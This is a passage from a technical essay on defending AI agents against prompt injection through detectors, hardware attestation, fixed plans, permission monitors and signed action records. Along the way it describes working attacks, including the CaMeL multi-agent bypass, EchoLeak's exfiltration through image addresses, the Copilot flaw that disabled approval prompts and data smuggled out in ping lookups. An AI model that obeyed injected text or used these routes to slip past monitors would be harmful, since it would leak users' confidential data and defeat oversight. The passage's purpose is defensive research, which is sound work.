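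False alarms also add up. PIGuard, for example, flagged a tool's message confirming a password change. Because many tasks involve several tool results, its false alarms would have stopped 60% of the AgentDojo tasks. Long documents have a similar problem if the detector scores them in passages. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% per passage becomes 98% for a document of 402 passages. That assumes independent errors, but passages from one document resemble each other, so the real rate would probably be lower, though still far above 1%.

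Liu's two agent benchmarks are too small to show whether any current detector could reach a false-positive rate of 0.09%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of their 1,872 harmless tool results, but even if those results were independent, its true rate could be as high as about 0.16%. At the 1% setting, this detector also missed nearly 40% of the attacks. Liu regards all of the catch rates as upper limits because the attacks were fixed.

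A detector that misses some attacks can still be useful, because an attack has to get past both the detector and the model. If the detector misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 1%, only 1 in 1,000 would succeed, assuming the two failures are independent. But attackers who adapt will look for text that defeats both.

Filters can also inspect what an agent sends out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. These were direct attacks on systems that users talk to. Filtering would be harder for the seller, whose filter would need to recognise the buyer's schedule even when summarised or translated, and still let the agent use it for quotations.

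### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

The buyer can't see from outside whether the seller runs any filter. Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional finance assistant advertised as giving fact-checked answers, whose developer has secretly switched off the fact-checker and told the model to recommend the company's own shares.

Their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, lets a developer prove that a public guardrail (a filter on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls) was in operation, without revealing the rest of the agent. It works as follows:

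1. The developer puts the guardrail into a wrapper program, *f*, whose source is public. The TEE loads *f* and measures it.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, including its system prompt. The measurement is already complete, so it doesn't cover the agent.
3. The wrapper starts a relay inside the TEE, which is the agent's only route to a language model. The guardrail checks the inputs, tool calls and outputs that pass through the relay.
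4. When the agent answers, the TEE signs the measurement of *f* and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user checks the signature and recomputes both.

These checks caught every case of tampering in the researchers' tests. The TEE added 25% to 38% to the time taken by the guardrail and the agent. In one test, a typical response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, a difference few people would mind. The machine cost only $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, but that was 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, because the whole guardrail program has to fit in the TEE's memory.

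The proof does not show that the content-safety guardrail ran the right model weights. The guardrail used Llama Guard 3 on an outside service, which the user had to trust, as with any remotely hosted model. Jin and colleagues let whoever checks the proof decide whether to trust that service. In their chat demonstration, the signed hash also omits the user's question, so a user can confirm that the guarded agent produced an answer, but not that it was responding to their question.

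A more important limitation for the buyer is that the system doesn't hide inputs or responses from the developer, who usually relays them. A dishonest seller could therefore copy the schedule into a second agent with no guardrail while the first agent kept producing valid proofs. To prevent this, the buyer needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and wrapper code that doesn't send the schedule outside it.

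The guardrail itself made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.56. The examples came from a collection of toxic chat, so the score measures content safety, not how well the guardrail would detect a prompt injection.

The proof that a guardrail ran is equally valid whether the guardrail blocked the stranger's email or detected nothing wrong with it. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that developers should not advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. They also warn that a malicious developer can write a private agent that gets its answers past the guardrail, and that an agent can bypass the guardrail altogether if a flaw in the wrapper lets it run commands inside the TEE. They suggest limiting the private part to text such as prompts, which can't run as code.

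The system is good at exposing developers who lie about having a guardrail. But in the schedule theft, the seller was honest and the attacker was an outsider, so protection depended on whether the guardrail detected the attacker.

### The cost of an open filter

The user needs the source of the wrapper and its guardrail to compute the expected measurement, but attackers can read that source too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes that attackers can systematically evade any single defence if they can see its internals or find the boundary between the inputs it classifies as harmful and harmless. It cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

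An attacker can find that line even if it isn't published, by sending the seller emails and noting which ones get a reply. Keeping it secret slows the attacker and gives the seller a chance to notice the probing. If the detector's weights are public, the attacker can practise in private, as with a rented model.

A detector has no secret key that each user can replace, so once somebody finds a text that gets past it, the same text works against every copy until the developer retrains it. People who favour openness often point to cryptography, where experts distrust secret algorithms, but a published cipher stays secure because each user does have such a key.

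But secrecy also makes a detector's weaknesses harder to find. Liu could test these fifteen only because their developers let outsiders download them. An evaluation in 2025 had concluded from BIPIA that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, and only a test on other data showed how badly it does elsewhere. If a secret detector had the same weakness, its seller could go on quoting the 95%. Even among Liu's open detectors, only two came with enough information about their training data for Liu to examine it.

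The dispute is easier to settle if we consider the routing code and the detector's weights separately. The routing code, which sends every email through the detector, should be public because an attacker learns little from it and the buyer needs it to confirm that no email bypasses the detector. I think whether to publish the weights depends on the attacker. Public testing protects better against strangers who reuse known attacks, while secrecy helps somewhat against a competitor who would spend a month preparing one email. A seller can publish the hash of secret weights without revealing them, but the buyer then needs some other reason to believe that the detector works.

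### Audits of private code and weights

An outside audit can supply that reason. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for developers who won't share their weights and auditors who won't share their tests. Each side checks the attestation of a TEE, then encrypts its material and sends it there. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, test code and test data. The statement goes into a public log.

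When a user connects later, another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the audited model's. Otherwise, the user receives each answer with a signed link to the audit score.

The same procedure could test a private injection detector. The buyer would learn, for example, that the detector with a given hash caught 80% of the auditor's attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and attackers would see neither the weights nor the test. Keeping the test data secret also stops the developer from training on it, as PIGuard's developers did with BIPIA. Schnabl and colleagues haven't tried the procedure on an injection detector. Their prototype tested a small Llama model on general knowledge, summarising and toxic chat.

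It was also slow and expensive. The TEE had no graphics processor and produced about 2 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to reduce the cost to perhaps five times that of ordinary ones. A detector is much smaller than a chat model, so the extra cost would matter less.

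I am more doubtful about the design's option for a developer to have a compressed copy of the model audited and then deploy the full one, with a signed record that the copy was made from the full model. That record doesn't prove that both versions resist the same attacks, so the buyer should ask for an audit of the exact weights in use. The buyer also can't inspect a secret test, so it has to trust that the auditor chose good attacks.

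Some questions about private code can't be answered with a test score. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor in a TEE, where it reads the owner's private files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The buyer could ask whether every incoming email passes through the filter before the model reads it. Each answer reveals at most 2 bits, so a limit of about 40 questions keeps the total disclosed about the code to at most about 80 bits.

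However, the auditor is itself a language model, so an owner who wanted a favourable verdict could plant an injection in the files it reads. Rowstron concedes that the auditor can't avoid reading the injection without doing a worse audit. The system instead keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, so the owner can't later deny having supplied the injection. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but the buyer gets the verdict without the record, and would have to suspect something before demanding it.

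Bicakci raises the same problem when considering whether a second model should clean the grant applications, asking who would then attest that model. A TEE could show which cleaning model ran, but the hostile text might mislead that model too. Fixed rules are easier to check. In Bicakci's design they run outside the TEE, so the hardware doesn't attest them, but an auditor with the original file can reapply the rules and check whether the result has the same hash.

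### What the buyer may infer

The value of an attested filter depends on how much of its job ordinary code can do. The table assumes that the buyer's engineers have read the public code and that the measurement matches.

| Filter | What the buyer can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code that deletes hidden characters | No email reaches the model with those characters in it | Anything in the visible text |
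| Code that accepts only authenticated senders | No unregistered sender's email reaches the model | What registered senders write or forward |
| Detector whose weights are in the measurement | This detector scored every email, at a known threshold | How many attacks it misses |
| Detector on an outside service | The code sent every email to that service | Which detector replied, and how many attacks it misses |
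| Private detector with an attested audit | These weights achieved this score on the auditor's test | Whether the test was good, and how the detector handles other attacks |

In the first two rows, the buyer has a guarantee about every possible email, because the rule is simple enough to verify by reading. In the last three, the buyer knows which detector is running, or at least which service the code calls, but has to rely on tests to judge how well it works. This is consistent with *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, which concludes that TEEs are poorly suited to detecting whether new content is malicious.

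The engineers should also check the code for two weaknesses that accuracy figures don't measure. Some inputs, such as attachments or notes in the agent's memory, may bypass the filter. The code may also let emails through when the filter gives no answer. If it does, an attacker can get an email through by overloading the detector first.

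## Fixed plans and permission monitors that limit a hijacked model

Filters and training are meant to stop the seller's model from obeying the stranger's email. Other designs assume that it sometimes will, and use ordinary code outside the model to limit what it can do when that happens.

### Plans, quarantined models and data labels

The seller's agent chose its next step after reading the email. In a plan-then-execute design, a planner turns a trusted request into a fixed list of steps, such as reading an enquiry, looking up prices and replying to the sender, before the agent opens any email. Ordinary code carries out the list, so an emailed request for the buyer's schedule can't add a step to fetch it.

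Some steps still need a model to read the email, for example to work out which parts a customer wants. In the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model writes the plan and never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and answers questions about it but has no tools. An injection that hijacks the quarantined model can only make it give a wrong answer.

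A wrong answer can still do damage. Suppose the plan has the quarantined model draft a reply using the email and some confidential notes. An injection could make the model copy the notes into the draft, and the plan would then send the draft. Data-flow tracking guards against this by labelling every value with its sources and with who may see it. A draft produced from confidential notes keeps their label, regardless of its content. A permission monitor, which is ordinary code that allows or denies tool calls by fixed rules, checks the labels before each call.

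CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines these ideas. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on it, explains, CaMeL works roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the answer in a labelled variable that the privileged model never sees.
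4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policies, which are Python functions that inspect the labels and can block the call.

An injection can therefore change the value of a variable but can't change the program. It can still influence which existing branch runs. If the program alerts a manager whenever an email contains a complaint, a stranger can trigger an alert by emailing a complaint.

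### Test results for CaMeL and multi-CaMeL

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it in systems where one agent hands out subtasks to others, and found a way around it. In their demonstration, which used three agents all running CaMeL, the user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents handled the database's contents as data, but the first agent's program then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

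Their successor system, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter blocks the request if any part of the instruction depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the data values, but the agent's privileged model never sees them.

The researchers compared the systems on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark they had adapted for several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model and design. They switched off CaMeL's label policies, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan.

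| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so these attacks were not very strong. Their weakness matters less here than it would for a filter, because better wording doesn't help an attacker whose text never reaches the planner. An adaptive attacker would instead look for mistakes in the interpreter, which has a known flaw. If a program sets a variable only when some untrusted condition holds, the interpreter can keep labelling the variable as trusted. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

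*AutoDojo* (2026), a separate benchmark, tested CaMeL and a similar defence called DRIFT. With four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, at most 6.4% of attacks succeeded against either defence.

The protection substantially reduces how many ordinary tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures to committing to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner foresaw the problem. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data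 for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued anyway.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its planner has to write a whole program instead of the short tool call an ordinary agent writes.

### A reference agent that never obeys

A benchmark can't show that no attack will ever succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposed a criterion that can be proved mathematically. Dongol extended it in the companion paper that introduced relative integrity.

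The real agent is again compared with the reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but treats untrusted content only as data. The real agent's model may also obey that content and make a tool call that isn't in the plan, using anything in the agent's memory. As a worst case, Dongol lets the attacker choose which texts the model treats as instructions and at which steps it obeys them. A result proved under this assumption doesn't depend on how well the model was trained.

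As before, *u* stands for trusted inputs, here including the user's private data, and *z* for untrusted content. *E*(*u*, *z*) is the record of a run, which lists the trusted inputs and the tool calls the monitor allowed, in order. *O*(*u*, *z*) is what the attacker can observe, such as messages sent to an address it controls. *E*ᵣ and *O*ᵣ are the corresponding record and observations for the reference agent. There are three properties, stated here in simplified form.

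Relative security is about leaks. If the attacker can use the real agent to tell two possible sets of private data apart, it must also be able to do so with the reference agent, though perhaps by sending different content:

if *O*(*u*₁, *z*) ≠ *O*(*u*₂, *z*), then *O*ᵣ(*u*₁, *z*′) ≠ *O*ᵣ(*u*₂, *z*′) for some *z*′

Relative integrity is about actions. Whatever the attacker can make the real agent do, some content must make the reference agent do too:

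for every *u* and *z*, *E*(*u*, *z*) = *E*ᵣ(*u*, *z*′) for some *z*′

Relative robustness requires relative integrity and also ties leaks to actions. For every leak, a single *z*′ has to reproduce the leak together with the records of both runs:

*O*ᵣ(*u*₁, *z*′) ≠ *O*ᵣ(*u*₂, *z*′), *E*ᵣ(*u*₁, *z*′) = *E*(*u*₁, *z*) and *E*ᵣ(*u*₂, *z*′) = *E*(*u*₂, *z*)

The formula for integrity is slightly stricter than Dongol's definition, which exempts behaviour that the attacker can't change. For example, an agent that always pays two people, whatever the invoice says, has a bug but satisfies Dongol's definition. The order of events in the record also matters. If an injection delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it, the agent makes its usual calls, but the reference agent could not have produced the resulting record.

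### Four invoices

Dongol's main example is an agent whose user asks it to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference agent makes one payment, using the amount and payee on the invoice. Suppose Bob's invoice is for £100 and the real agent obeys any instruction in the invoice.

| Content of the invoice | What the real agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Pays Bob £100 | Yes, from the same invoice |
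| An added instruction to make Mallory the payee | Pays Mallory £100 | Yes, from an invoice with Mallory in the payee field |
| An added instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Pays Bob £100 and Mallory £1,000 | No, because it never pays twice |
| An added instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob £100 and deletes the email | No, because it never deletes anything |

Relative integrity permits the changed payee even though the model followed an injected instruction. Let *z* be the invoice with the instruction and *z*′ a plain invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field. Then *E*(*u*, *z*) and *E*ᵣ(*u*, *z*′) are the same record, a single payment of £100 to Mallory. Anyone who could add the instruction could have filled in the payee field instead, so the attacker gained nothing new when the model followed it. The weakness is in the plan, which the developer can fix, for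 instance by having it pay only the user's contacts. Once an agent has relative integrity, the developer only needs to verify such a check on the reference agent.

The second payment is different because the plan contains one payment command and never repeats it. Every record *E*ᵣ(*u*, *z*′) therefore has at most one payment, whatever *z*′ contains, while the real agent's record has two. The proof only requires counting payments, not interpreting any text.

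### Leaks that the reference agent also has

Relative security treats intended disclosure the same way. Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar does not violate relative security, because an honest meeting request would have obtained it too. If the injection makes the assistant add a password reset code, that is a violation, because the reference agent would not send that code in response to any email.

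An agent can pass both tests and still be badly insecure, which is why Dongol needed relative robustness. Consider a support agent that holds a customer's order details and a credential for checking who is asking. It uses a quarantined model to check whether an incoming email contains the credential, and sends the details if the model outputs yes. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes an email that makes the model output yes. For any one customer, the reference agent would have sent the same reply to an email with the right credential, so security and integrity both hold. But the attacker's email works for every customer, which no single email can do with the reference agent.

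Dongol found real examples in recorded data from Tensor Trust, a game in which players protect accounts with prompts that contain an access code. One 18-character input got past 43 of the 77 working defences players tried it on, even though those 43 used 36 different codes. The remedy is to check the credential in ordinary code and use the model only to find it in the email.

### Withdrawing tools in time

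Dongol also judged small models of common defences. These are the main results:

| Defence | Security | Integrity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor withdraws tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Plan locks tools before the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Call limit that the plan uses up before that read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| User approves the exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |
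| Quarantined model with data labels | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| List of allowed arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Quarantined model without labels | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Plan locks tools after an untrusted read | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Call limit that an injection can use up first | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User approves the tool but not the exact call | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Marking untrusted text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

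The first row has the most general proof. At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection might call and keeps them withdrawn while that content is in the model's context. Dongol calls this a fence. It guarantees all three properties for every plan if each injection is a single call and the attacker fixes in advance when the model will obey.

Before the first read, the context window contains no injected instructions for the model to obey. After it, the monitor denies every injected call, and a denied call changes nothing, so we can treat the reference agent as waiting during that step. Every other step is the same for both agents, so their records match and the attacker sees the same things. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

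The timing of tool locks matters because an injection can act at any moment after the agent reads it. If the agent reads an email, then some private data, and the email tool is locked only after that, an injection in the email can make the agent send the data before the lock. Locking the tool between the two reads is still too late if the agent remembers private data from an earlier session. An agent that works through many emails is also vulnerable if it gets its tools back for the next email while the last one is still in its context window. Clearing the context window before restoring the tools solves this.

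Approvals have a similar weakness. If a user approves the use of the email tool, an injection can use up that approval on a message of its own. If the user approves the exact message, the most an injection can do is send that same message slightly early. (An attacker who can time messages precisely may still learn something from this.)

Defences that pass only one test are useful against one kind of harm. A list of allowed arguments stops an injection from attaching private data to a web address, but the injection can still make the agent fetch a permitted address that isn't in the plan. A quarantined model without labels can't take extra actions, but it can put private notes into an answer that the agent was already going to send.

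Marking untrusted text fails because a worst-case model follows instructions in that text despite the marks. Marking works if we assume that the model follows the marks, but the guarantee then depends on the model's weights again.

### EchoLeak and the Copilot settings flaw

EchoLeak, the attack that leaked data through an image address in Copilot's answer, violates relative security. If the private data changes but the email stays the same, the user's software requests a different image, whereas the reference agent would request the same one. The attack doesn't violate relative integrity, because Copilot's answers could include images anyway and the definition allows a different *z*′ for each possible *u*. For any given private data, an honest email whose image address happened to contain that data would have led to the same request.

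CVE-2025-53773, the flaw that let an injection switch off GitHub Copilot's approval prompts, gets the opposite results from EchoLeak. Relative security holds because the command in the published demonstration only opened a calculator and revealed nothing. Relative integrity fails because the reference agent would never have run the command. Catching both flaws therefore requires testing for unrequested actions as well as leaks.

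In Dongol's models, a fence fixes both EchoLeak and the Copilot flaw. For EchoLeak, it stops the agent from loading images once it has read an email, so harmless emails lose their images too. For the Copilot flaw, protecting the settings is a fix that sacrifices less functionality, and since version 1.104 Microsoft's code editor has required the user's approval before the agent can edit them.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

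The verdicts apply to simplified models of these products. The model of EchoLeak has one piece of private data and one email, and leaves out Copilot's search through the user's files and the injection detector that the real attack evaded. A verdict can therefore show that a design is unsound, but a favourable one doesn't prove that the product is secure.

The plan also has to exist before the agent reads anything untrusted. Most agents today let the model choose each call as it goes, so there is no plan for a reference agent to follow and the criterion doesn't apply to them. Dongol also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, and models whose obedience depends on private data or the monitor's earlier responses.

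Everything else depends on the planner, the monitor, the code that runs the plan, and the sources of the user's inputs, all of which the proof assumes are trustworthy. A calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can put invitations in it.

The definitions have two weaknesses. A monitor that denies every call satisfies all three properties, so a developer has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. Relative security doesn't limit how much an attacker learns at once. If the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret is right, an injection that reveals the whole secret still satisfies the definition, because the attacker could in principle have distinguished any two secrets by guessing.

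### One hash for every model

The buyer needs *F*(*c*, *w*, *k*, *u*, *z*) to stay within the acceptable actions *G*(*u*) for every *u* and *z*, which tests of the seller's weights *w* can't establish. Under relative integrity, *G*(*u*) is the set of actions the reference agent could take. If a monitor guarantees that even a worst-case model stays within this set, the requirement holds for every *w* as well as every *u* and *z*. The buyer then needs the proof and the hash of the monitor and its surrounding code.

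For this purpose, it no longer matters which model the seller runs. The seller can change models every month or keep the weights secret, and no one has to repeat the injection tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise calls for security arguments that hold across models. The choice of model still affects the quality of the work. The model's location also matters, because whoever operates a model outside the TEE can read the schedule.

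Attestation also supports several of the proof's assumptions. The buyer's engineers can read the code and confirm that every tool call goes through the monitor, that no email reaches the model before the monitor has recorded the read, and that a new session clears the old emails. The hash then shows that the seller is running this code. It can't show who can write to the seller's calendar, because that depends on a different system.

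The proofs about agents concern a mathematical description of a monitor, so the buyer also needs evidence that the seller's actual code matches that description. Producing that evidence seems feasible for a small program. Dongol verified C code for several enclaves directly, including the repaired TeeRex example, and the programs without loops needed about four lines of proof per line of code.

The other gap is the plan, which in CaMeL a model writes anew for each request, so nobody can approve its hash in advance. But a sales agent does the same few jobs repeatedly, so the seller's engineers could write plans for those jobs by hand and include them in the measurement.

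A plan for enquiries might start a fresh session for each email, give the quarantined model only that email, extract part numbers and quantities, look up the prices and reply to the sender. The stranger's email could still cause wrong part numbers and an absurd quotation, but the reply could not reveal the buyer's schedule, because this plan never opens other customers' files and the quarantined model never receives them. The buyer's engineers could confirm this by reading the plan, and it would be true of any email the stranger might write.

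### Omega: attestation with a policy engine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines attestation with a permission monitor. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, connected to a protected graphics processor. It uses the privilege levels that AMD's chips provide within such a machine, giving the highest to a small component that measures the other software, the next to the policy engine, and the lowest to the agents and their models. An agent must go through the policy engine to call a tool or contact another agent. The engine checks each request and either forwards it or returns an error.

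Policies can restrict which servers, tools and arguments an agent may use, limit the number of calls, and require the user's permission. The user attests the platform once. After that, each answer comes with a signed report covering the agent's code, the model, the policies in force, the input and the result. The policies would be the most useful part of the report for the buyer, who could refuse to send a schedule to any agent whose policy lets it email arbitrary addresses.

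Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack on the model GPT OSS 120B, using simulated tools. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them, though for one kind of attack this assumes that the user refuses permission. The researchers wrote each policy for the attack it would face, so the result shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that a developer would think of the right rules beforehand.

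Blocking attacks didn't fully restore the agent's accuracy. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary requests, 71% when its context contained malicious text, and 81% when the policies were also on. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model.

The prototype didn't yet have the separate privilege levels that would keep a compromised agent away from the policy engine, and the researchers tested it without the trusted boot procedure that would prove which engine had loaded. Bodea and colleagues formally verified the attestation protocol but not the engine. A buyer could therefore be confident about where a result came from, but would have only tests as evidence that the engine enforces its policies correctly.

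Omega's agents choose their calls as they go, so Dongol's properties don't apply to them directly, but the catalogue still helps in judging Omega's policies. One of Omega's example policies allows only one call to the purchasing tool, to prevent repeated purchases. An attacker could use an injection to make the agent buy a different item with that call. The call limit in the catalogue has the same weakness and fails all three tests. The policy would also need to specify what the agent may buy.

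### Blocked work and permitted harm

Monitors often block legitimate work along with attacks. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A monitor that withdraws the payment tool once the agent has read the bill stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees allows the legitimate payment and blocks the one to the attacker, though an injection could still get the agent to pay an approved company twice.

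Open-ended tasks are harder still. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent gets its task from a user's sentence, and that the task may change during the work. Translating that sentence into precise permissions is an unsolved research problem. Fixed plans are therefore realistic for preparing quotations, but much less so for an agent that handles whatever comes in that day.

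A permission monitor can enforce its rules correctly and still allow harm if the rules permit a dangerous action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its rules let it run the network-testing command "ping" without asking. Ping looks up the address of whatever site it is given, and a researcher showed that an injection could hide stolen data in that lookup.

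The seller could limit these drawbacks by dividing the work between two agents. An attested agent with fixed plans would handle quotations and hold customers' confidential files. A more flexible agent could answer everything else in the sales inbox, as long as it can't access those files or give orders to the first agent.

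## Signed records of what the agent did

If the buyer's schedule turns up at a competitor, the buyer will want to know who received it and why the seller's agent sent it. The attestation shows neither, because it identifies the agent's software but doesn't record what the agent did. Several proposals from 2026 therefore add signed records of an agent's actions and tie them to the attestation.

The value of a signed record depends on when somebody checks it. Checking before the action takes effect can prevent the harm, while checking shortly afterwards can detect the hijack and perhaps limit the damage. Attribution, which means working out what input caused the action and who is responsible, can take weeks, so it comes too late to prevent that harm.

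### Action evidence packages

Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, describes an "action evidence package", a signed record of one action, the authority for it and its outcome. The document is an IETF draft that no working group has adopted. Its sixth revision, of 31 August, will lapse on 4 March 2027. For an email from the seller's agent, the main fields would look like this:

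| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | A number that the seller uses only once |
| Authority | Hash of the permission under which the agent acted |
| Action | Hash of the exact request to the email tool |
| Outcome | Hash of the mail server's reply |
| Previous record (optional) | Hash of the record before this one |
| Platform evidence | Hash of the hardware's signed evidence |

The recorder, which is ordinary code, fills in these fields at the point where the action can take effect. The hardware can also include a hash of the record and a fresh nonce in what it signs, so that nobody can later attach a different outcome to the same evidence.

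In the draft's example, a person authorises an agent to pay one named supplier, up to a limit and before a deadline. A verifier appraises the platform, and the relying party separately checks that the payment is within those terms, that nobody has used the action identifier before, and that the hashes match what it saw itself.

In a companion paper, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), Sokolov separates the verdict on the platform from the verdict on authority. Sokolov is most interested in actions that look authorised but come from a platform that has changed. In the schedule theft, by contrast, the platform was exactly what the seller said it was. The theft shows up as unauthorised if the authority field refers to a permission to use the schedule only for the buyer's quotation, but it passes both checks if the field refers to a general permission to send sales email.

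The draft states that tying a self-reported action to a sound platform doesn't make it an independently observed fact. Linking records by hash also doesn't stop somebody from removing the latest ones or showing different versions to different people.

Sokolov tested the platform half of the scheme with Veraison, an open-source verifier, and a software imitation of a security chip. Veraison accepted the expected state and rejected altered ones. However, the Veraison scheme used in the test never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one Veraison had issued, so old evidence could have passed as new. A buyer who relies on someone else's verifier should ask whether it makes this comparison.

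### Records signed by somebody else

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects to any log produced by the agent or the company that runs it. A compromised agent can omit or invent entries, and the company can rewrite them. Attestation weakens this objection for prompt injection, because an injection takes over the model but does not change the recorder's code. The buyer's engineers can confirm that the recorder is separate from the model and that no tool can write to its log. The objection still applies once the log leaves the TEE.

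In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the service that receives the agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and publishes it in a public log. This takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per request, but at the time of the paper no service had adopted Sello. An agent that contacts no participating service leaves no receipts, and whoever runs the log can withhold some receipts without invalidating the rest.

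In the theft, the seller's mail provider could sign a receipt for the outgoing message. The receipt would contain only a hash of the message and would go to the seller, who owns the agent. The buyer couldn't decrypt it. If the seller agreed to share the receipt, it could still confirm or contradict the seller's own record.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, covers a different exchange, the one between an agent and a remotely hosted model. The provider, or another issuer the client trusts, signs a statement that a particular request led to a particular response. Models often return text in pieces, so AEX links the pieces together. Let *r* be a hash of the request as the client sent it, *e* a hash of the request after any declared rewriting, and *y*ᵢ the *i*th piece of the response. Leaving out some labels, the calculation is

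*g*₀ = Hash(*r*, *e*), then *g*ᵢ = Hash(*g*ᵢ₋₁, Hash(*i*, *y*ᵢ))

The issuer signs the last value. If anyone changes, drops or reorders a piece, the client computes a different value and the check fails. Companies that legitimately alter requests or responses in transit, for instance to remove personal details, can add signed receipts for their changes.

AEX does not prove that the response is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that the provider used particular weights. A dishonest issuer can also sign a false statement. If the seller rented its model, an AEX statement could show that the model returned the tool call that sent the schedule, which would help clear the seller's staff of forging the call. That statement would be just as valid as one for an honest quotation.

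### AEGIS, step by step

With AEGIS, Li and colleagues compare an agent's records with rules while the agent is still working. They built the system for research computing clusters, where many users' jobs share machines and storage. A hijacked agent there has its user's full access, and it can smuggle data out through its encrypted connection to a hosted model. AEGIS works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a profile of what its task allows. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, computing resources and the flow of data between projects. A person can write it, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job.
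2. A small program inside the operating system watches the agent's system calls, which are its requests to open files, connect to addresses, start programs and so on.
3. Every second, by default, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of evidence. It contains the files and addresses used, the volume of data moved and a hash of the process's state.
4. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile and gives a verdict, from compliant to critical violation. It also looks across agents. If one agent writes to a location and another soon reads from it, the verifier can flag a hidden channel.
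5. The cluster's job scheduler responds according to severity. It can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues assume that the operating system's kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy. A company could measure the kernel and collector in a TEE, which would give an outsider some reason to share that assumption.

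They ran four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected every one:

| Attack | Median delay | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a shared data file | 500 ms | 68 bytes |
| Hostile text left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 500 ms | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool that returns hidden instructions | 500 ms | 519 bytes |
| Several agents that pass data along to get it out | 500 ms | 503 bytes |

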